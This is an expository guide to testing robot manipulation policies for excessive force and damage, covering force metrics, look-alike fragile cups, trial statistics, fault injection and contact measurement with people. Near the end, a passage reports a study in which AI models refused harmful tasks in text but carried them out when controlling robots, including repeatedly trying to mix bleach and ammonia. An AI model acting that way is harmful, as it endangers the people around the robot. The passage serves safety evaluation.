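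The student policies trained in simulation adapt to mass, friction and outside forces that they can't see, but fragility is not among these properties. Their method is still the most promising route to learned probing, because the builder controls what is hidden and can simulate as many breakages as training requires. It would need simulated cups that break at different forces, a realistic relationship between a cup's weakness and how it responds to touch, and a stage of training in which the student can learn to tap objects, which its teacher never needed to do. Until someone shows that this works on real objects, the builder should set the force limit outside the policy and use learning to stay within it.

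## Testing a robot for unsafe contact

Researchers usually test a robot policy by counting how often it completes its task. To judge whether a robot is safe, a tester also has to measure force and damage, and include objects whose weakness the robot can't see.

### Why task success is not enough

In *Tabero*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated test in which a robot arm picks up groceries, such as butter or orange juice, and puts them in a basket. Each instruction tells the robot to do this "firmly" or "tightly", or else "gently" or "softly". To produce gentle demonstrations, they replayed recorded movements with the gripper's stiffness and damping cut to a quarter or a tenth of normal.

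The table shows how three policies behaved when told to be gentle.

| Policy | Success | Average grip force | Maximum grip force |
|---|---|---|---|
| No touch, gripper only opens or closes | 87% | 34.6 N | 65.0 N |
| Touch, gentle demonstrations at a quarter of normal | 79% | 8.5 N | 19.9 N |
| Touch, gentle demonstrations at a tenth of normal | 52% | 3.7 N | 11.4 N |

These forces are totals for both fingers, so 8.5 N means about 4.3 N per finger. The first policy succeeded most often, but it gripped almost as hard when told to be gentle (34.6 N on average) as when told to be firm (35.8 N).

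Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to touch, but the first policy also had a gripper that could only open or close. Another policy received no touch readings but learned to output a target force, which its controller reached using fingertip force measurements. That policy gripped with 3.1 N and succeeded 45% of the time. Much of the gentleness therefore seems to come from commanding a force and measuring it at the fingers, whether or not the policy receives touch readings. On six of the 36 reproducible contact tasks in *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), policies with vision and touch did not do meaningfully better than policies with vision alone. A tester should therefore measure how gently a robot handles things and give it no credit for having touch sensors.

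Nothing in Wu and colleagues' simulation can break, so their results don't show how many objects each grip would break. Park and colleagues estimated this for ten publicly available policies by comparing the forces in simulated grasps with the forces calculated to cause damage. On six kinds of fragile object, including eggs, strawberries and paper cups, the policies completed the task in 48.3% of attempts but did so without damage in only 13.5%. The policies mostly commanded the gripper to open or close almost fully, whatever the object. In Balaji and colleagues' simulated kitchen, a policy called GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so without damaging anything in only 4%.

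### Four force metrics and what they miss

Wu and colleagues measure two kinds of force. Grip force is twice the smaller of the two fingers' squeezing forces. Applied force is the net force of both fingers on the object, which rises when the robot pushes the object against something. They report each in two ways:

- Average grip force is the mean while the fingers are in contact with the object.
- Maximum grip force is the mean of the highest 5% of readings in an attempt.
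- Average applied force is the mean size of the net force during contact.
- Maximum applied force is the mean of its highest 5% of readings.

Each of the two maximum values is an average of the highest 5% of readings, so it can understate a brief peak. The simulator records 20 readings a second, so in a ten-second attempt the highest 5% are ten readings, or half a second of contact. If nine of them are 4 N and one is 30 N, the "maximum" is 6.6 N. A hard knock can also last only about 30 milliseconds and fall between two readings. If one finger hits the object before the other arrives, the grip force is zero, and the blow appears only in the applied force.

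The metrics are still useful for checking whether a robot has understood an instruction. Wu and colleagues tested their most gently trained policy on two adverbs that were not in its training data. It gripped with an average of 14.5 N when told to work "lightly" and 18.1 N when told to work "forcefully". The familiar words produced 3.7 N ("gently" or "softly") and 32.4 N ("firmly" or "tightly").

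Wu and colleagues conclude that the forces match the words' meanings. The forces are in the right order, as they were for two other versions of the policy, but the gap is small. Asking the robot to handle something "lightly" produces about four times as much force as "gently", with a maximum of 40.8 N. The average might also combine soft and hard grips. A tester should try the words that users are likely to say and check the force in every attempt.

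### Pairs that look the same

Benchmarks of fragile handling usually include objects that look fragile. Park and colleagues chose their objects partly because a robot could recognise them and infer from their appearance how to grip them. Such objects fairly test whether a policy uses visual information, but this selection leaves out objects whose fragility is not visible.

The direct test for hidden fragility uses pairs of objects that look the same but differ in strength. Real cups are hard to match and each weak one can break only once, so most trials need a resettable stand-in. One design is a cup split down the middle, its halves held apart by an internal strut that gives way when the squeeze exceeds a set force. A force sensor in line with the strut records the grip force. The weak cup might give way at 6 N per finger and the strong one at 60 N. The strut should stay stiff until it gives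 way, because gradual softening would give the robot a warning that a ceramic cup doesn't.

The weak cup and its twin must match in weight, surface, stiffness and appearance. To check appearance, the tester can train an image classifier on photographs of the cups. If it picks the weak one more than half the time in new photographs, the cups are visibly different. A computer should choose the order of the cups at random, and whoever operates the robot should not know which cup is on the table.

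What counts as good behaviour depends on whether touch can reveal the weakness:

- If the twins feel and sound the same until one gives way, the robot can't tell them apart. It should handle both gently enough for the weak one.
- If the weak one also gives a dull note when tapped, as a cracked cup often does, a robot that probes well should use less force on it, before any damage.

The second kind of test needs real cracked cups, or substitutes that sound like them. Given 20 pairs of one weak cup and one strong cup, a robot that can't tell them apart would use less force on the weak cup in about 10 pairs, and would reach 15 or more only about 2% of the time. A reasonable pass mark is therefore 15 if the builder claims that the robot detects weakness. No published study appears to have run this test on a robot.

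### Heavy objects, unfamiliar objects and faults

A robot could pass every test with fragile cups by gripping everything weakly. The trials therefore also need sturdy objects that slip out of a loose grip as controls.

Park and colleagues used a walnut and a plum as sturdy controls. They retrained one policy on data in which the gripper closed less on fragile objects. The policy's rate of success without damage rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, but its overall success rate on the fragile objects fell from 70.8% to 38.9%. Before retraining, it moved each control in 12 of 12 attempts. Afterward, it moved the walnut in 9 and the plum in 6.

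To find out whether the policy had simply learned to grip weakly, Park and colleagues tested it on a slippery ice cube. It closed the gripper almost fully and succeeded in 7 of 12 attempts, compared with 6 before retraining. A weak grip therefore probably doesn't explain the losses, but the different training data and settings may. The walnut needs only 0.1 N per finger and the plum 0.5 N, so neither can reveal a weak grip. A 1 kg pan is a better control because it needs about 12 N per finger at a friction coefficient of 0.4.

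Testers also need fragile objects from categories absent from training, including objects with familiar names but new materials. Park and colleagues' retrained policy still damaged every paper cup and plastic portion cup it moved, because its training data labelled all cups alike. According to *RoboPRO* (2026), policies that do almost perfectly in the standard test get much worse after modest changes in camera position, lighting, wording or objects. A tester should vary all four during the force trials, since a robot that misjudges a cup's position by a centimetre may hit it.

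The last group of trials introduces faults, which show whether the force cap works when the rest of the system doesn't:

- A fingertip sensor sticks at zero, or reads half the true force.
- Touch readings arrive 100 milliseconds late.
- The camera image freezes just before contact.
- The computer running the policy stops while the gripper is closing.
- Someone tells the robot that a thin glass is a steel mug.

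An extra 100 milliseconds of delay is easy to overlook, but if the hand is moving at 23 mm/s with an arm stiffness of 1000 N/m, the delay moves the hand's target position another 2.3 mm and adds 2.3 N. If the builder chose that speed for a 5 N limit, the total could reach 7.3 N and break the cracked cup, whose limit was about 6 N.

### What to record

Zhang and colleagues say that safety research on vision-language-action models still needs, among other things, standard measures of force and of broken limits. Until these exist, a tester can record the following for every trial.

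| Measurement | How to obtain it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | Highest single reading from a sensor in the object | Whether a brittle object would survive |
| Rate of rise | Steepest increase, in newtons per second | How long the robot had to react |
| Impulse | Force added up over the time of an impact | How hard a blow was overall |
| Force above the minimum | Grip force minus the force at which the object slips | How much of the squeeze was unnecessary |
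| Force before information | Highest force before touch could have changed the robot's command | How far the robot relied on its first guess |
| Damage | Inspection straight afterwards and, for fruit, a day later | Whether the object is still fit for use |
| Whether the robot noticed | The robot's own report, compared with the inspection | Whether it would serve a drink in a cracked glass |

The force sensor should be in the object or on the table, because a wrist sensor can't measure how hard the gripper squeezes, and in a fault trial the robot's own readings are deliberately wrong. Taking 1,000 readings a second is enough to catch the first peak of an impact, which may come 16 milliseconds after contact.

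Force before information, the least familiar of these measures, is the force a robot applies between first touch and the earliest moment it could have responded, including its reaction delay. Han's gripper, for example, registered contact only at 1.25 N, so it pressed at least that hard before it could respond. No probing strategy could make that gripper safe for an object that breaks at 1 N.

A tester also has to count false reports of damage, because otherwise a robot that reports every cup as broken would get a perfect score for noticing damage. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that watches video to catch failures during a task, such as spills and slips, but a crack on the inside of a cup would be much harder to see. *SafeStage* (2026) scores safety separately before, during and after a task, which helps a tester distinguish a robot that grips too hard from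 one that grips well but leaves a glass at the table's edge.

### How many trials a low breakage rate needs

Suppose the robot breaks an object in a share p of its grasps, and each grasp is independent of the others. The chance of n grasps without a break is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest breakage rate that a clean run can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

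Even after 46 clean grasps, the number each controller made in Wang and colleagues' tests of SAFE, a robot's breakage rate could be as high as about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean grasps.

A plan that allows no breaks is the shortest, but many good robots fail it. The last column of the table gives the chance that a robot with a true breakage rate of 0.1% passes the test for a 1% rate.

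| Breaks allowed | Grasps to show less than 5% | Grasps to show less than 1% | Chance that a 0.1% robot passes the 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 97% |

The tester has to choose the row before starting. Adding trials after a break until the numbers look acceptable makes the stated confidence false.

The trials must also resemble the robot's work. Three hundred grasps of one sturdy mug provide almost no information about other cups. Even a test on 300 different cups may mislead, because the result is an average. If 5% of the cups are thin, an overall breakage rate of 1% could mean that the robot breaks one thin cup in five. Testing the thin cups separately is better and takes fewer trials, because grasping a sturdy cup reveals little about breakage.

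Recording the peak force of each grasp gives the tester more information than counting breaks alone. A robot that broke nothing in 60 grasps but twice reached 9 N is worse than one that never exceeded 4 N, although a count of breaks rates them equally. If the tester can estimate how strength varies between objects, they can use the peaks to calculate an expected breakage rate. In the running example, a steady 5 N breaks about 0.06% of all cups, and confirming that rate by counting would take about 5,000 grasps without a break. The calculated rate depends on the accuracy of the assumed strengths, so the tester still has to test some real objects.

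### What simulators leave out

Simulated trials are attractive for tests that need hundreds of grasps because they are cheap and break no real objects. But their results can be no more accurate than the damage model that researchers add to the simulator.

Balaji and colleagues' health score depends on the total force on an object, not on the area over which it acts. Area matters for brittle objects such as the egg in the first section, whose cracking force varied about fourfold with the size of the loaded patch. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their damage models are approximations that may differ from real damage.

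Park and colleagues do account for the contact. After each simulated attempt, they feed the recorded grasp into a separate program that calculates the stress inside the object. This is more realistic but slow; one calculation for a small paper cup took 49 minutes. Because the program runs only after the attempt ends, a cracked egg behaves like a whole one while the robot is handling it, so the method can't test whether the robot would notice the crack or respond to it.

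Their method leaves out other factors in hidden fragility. It assumes that every egg has the same shell, whereas real shells vary in strength by around 15% even among hens of the same age. It also assumes that no egg has an old crack and that damage from repeated squeezes does not accumulate. Drops and blows are ignored because the method counts a contact as a grasp only if it lasts at least 0.2 seconds.

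The recorded forces depend on the simulator's settings. When Park and colleagues halved them, as a gripper half as stiff would, the rate of success without damage rose from 13.5% to as much as 24.9%. When they doubled the forces, up to the motor's limit, the rate fell to 3.6%. In each case, the policies completed the task without damage far less often than they completed it at all, so the main finding stands. But 13.5% should not be taken as the rate for a real gripper, and Park and colleagues warn against treating their results as a guarantee of safe behaviour.

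Simulation is good for comparing policies and for finding the situations in which they press too hard. The final trials need real contact.

### Measuring contact with people

Testers usually measure how hard a robot would hit a person by having it hit an instrument instead. The instrument has a force sensor behind a spring, a rubbery cover that stands in for soft tissue, and a film that records pressure. ISO described such measurements in a 2023 specification, ISO/PAS 5672.

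The spring in the measuring instrument must be as stiff as the body part it represents. If a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg hits a trapped forearm at 0.1 m/s, the impact formula gives a peak force of 45 N at the forearm's listed stiffness of 40,000 N/m. With a softer spring of 10,000 N/m, the instrument would read only 22 N for the same impact, so testing on a foam dummy can make a dangerous robot look safe.

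To measure a trapping contact, the tester bolts the instrument to something solid and drives the robot into it with the same motion the robot would make in use. The tester compares the peak force in the first half-second with the limit for brief contact, and the force after that with the limit for sustained contact. The tester should repeat this in several arm positions and with each tool the robot may hold.

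The test needs two changes for home and care robots. First, their force caps may be only a few newtons, so the instrument has to be accurate at that level as well as at the 100 N or more typical of factory tests. Second, the person may be hidden, so the tester can lay the instrument under a blanket, ask the robot to fold the blanket, and measure how hard it presses before it backs away.

### What tests of stated judgement can catch

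In another kind of test, the model controlling the robot answers questions about what is safe. These tests cover semantic safety but not contact safety. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its robot models, also distinguishes between the two.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV, the best-known benchmark for semantic safety, which is based partly on hospital injury reports. The benchmark gives a model a description or picture of a situation and tests whether it can identify undesirable instructions. The paper's examples of semantic safety include carrying a wine glass upright, but a model can apply that rule correctly without being able to determine how hard the robot should grip the stem.

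*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark in ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written injury scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images that are each paired with a limit on the robot's body, such as a maximum load. On average, three leading models of the time identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios. When asked to point to objects in the images that the robot could safely handle, they broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Limits on the type and shape of the gripper caused the most errors.

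For the videos, the models also had to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by up to 0.75 seconds on average. A grip force rising at 20 N per second grows by 15 N in that time, so such judgements can't replace a fast force cap.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to what a robot does. It tests a model on refusing unsafe commands to the robot, predicting whether a task is possible, and asking a person for help when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Asking for help is often the right response when the model has any reason to suspect that a cup is cracked. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the documentation for the model released with this benchmark, reports significant gains in semantic safety but still advises against using the model for safety-critical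 work, including healthcare.

A model that answers safely in text may still act unsafely when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five harmful tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when answering in text, but only 18 to 25% when controlling a simulated robot, depending on how they gave their commands. Six of them then controlled a real robot by commanding the position of its gripper, and refused in 18% of 612 trials.

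Telling the simulated robot's model what the objects were did not change the gap, so missing information doesn't explain it. Some models named the hazard and still continued the task. In pouring trials, Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels 21 times and tried to mix the two in 18 of those cases. The study used one wording per task and few trials for each combination of model and task, but the choice of wording is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

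A builder should run semantic tests on the complete robot, with the same cameras and commands it will use at work. These tests can catch a robot that would hand a child hot coffee or try to lift something too heavy for it, but they can't detect excessive force during an acceptable task, such as squeezing a cup with 20 N while carrying it.

### A pass-or-fail plan

Suppose a robot clears cups and pans from a kitchen table. It may apply up to 5 N per finger to cups and 20 N to pans it recognises, and unplanned contact must stay below 5 N. Before the first trial, the builder freezes the software and writes down these limits as the pass criteria.

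| Stage | Trials | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Weak surrogate cups, 300 g, that give way at 6 N | 60 | None gives way, and the robot delivers at least 54 |
| Strong twins, mixed in at random | 60 | The robot delivers at least 54 |
| Pans weighing 1 kg | 60 | The robot delivers at least 54 |
| Real fragile objects from six categories absent from training | 60 | No damage, including on the next day |
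| Weak surrogates, with a fault introduced during the grasp | 60 | None gives way |
| Contact with the force instrument, some of it under a blanket | 30 | Every peak is below 5 N after adding the measurement error |

Delivering 54 of 60 objects shows, with 95% confidence, that the robot succeeds more than 80% of the time. This requirement is meant to catch robots that are too cautious. If the robot refuses a cup, a pan or an unfamiliar object, the tester adds another trial, because otherwise a robot could pass the damage tests by touching nothing. The robot fails if it refuses cups or pans more than six times. In the fault stage, stopping safely counts as a pass.

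If no weak surrogate gives way in 60 grasps, the robot exceeds 6 N in fewer than 5% of such grasps. In the running example, about 3% of thin cups break below 6 N, so even if every grip above 6 N broke a thin cup, the robot would break at most about 8% of them. That is 0.4% of all cups when 5% are thin and the rest are sound. Showing the same limit with cups picked at random would take about 770 grasps without a break. The reduction in grasps depends on the assumed share and strength of thin cups, so the builder needs records from real kitchens to support both assumptions.

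The 30 contacts should use the worst conditions the builder can find, including the robot's highest speed, heaviest load and stiffest pose, because a low average rate isn't good enough for contact with a person. The builder should also compare the readings with the force calculated from the impact formula. If the readings are well below it, the builder has probably missed the worst case.

The plan takes 330 trials, or 11 hours at two minutes each. A robot that causes damage in 0.1% of grasps would pass the three stages that allow no damage about five times in six, while one that causes damage in 1% would pass about one time in six.

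If the robot fails a stage, the builder has to find the cause, fix it and start that stage again from zero. Retrying the same software in the hope of a better result invalidates the test, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A robot that exceeds 6 N in 5% of its grasps has about a 5% chance of completing 60 grasps without exceeding that limit, but a 38% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. After changing the software, the finger pads or the kind of crockery, the builder also has to repeat every stage the change could affect.
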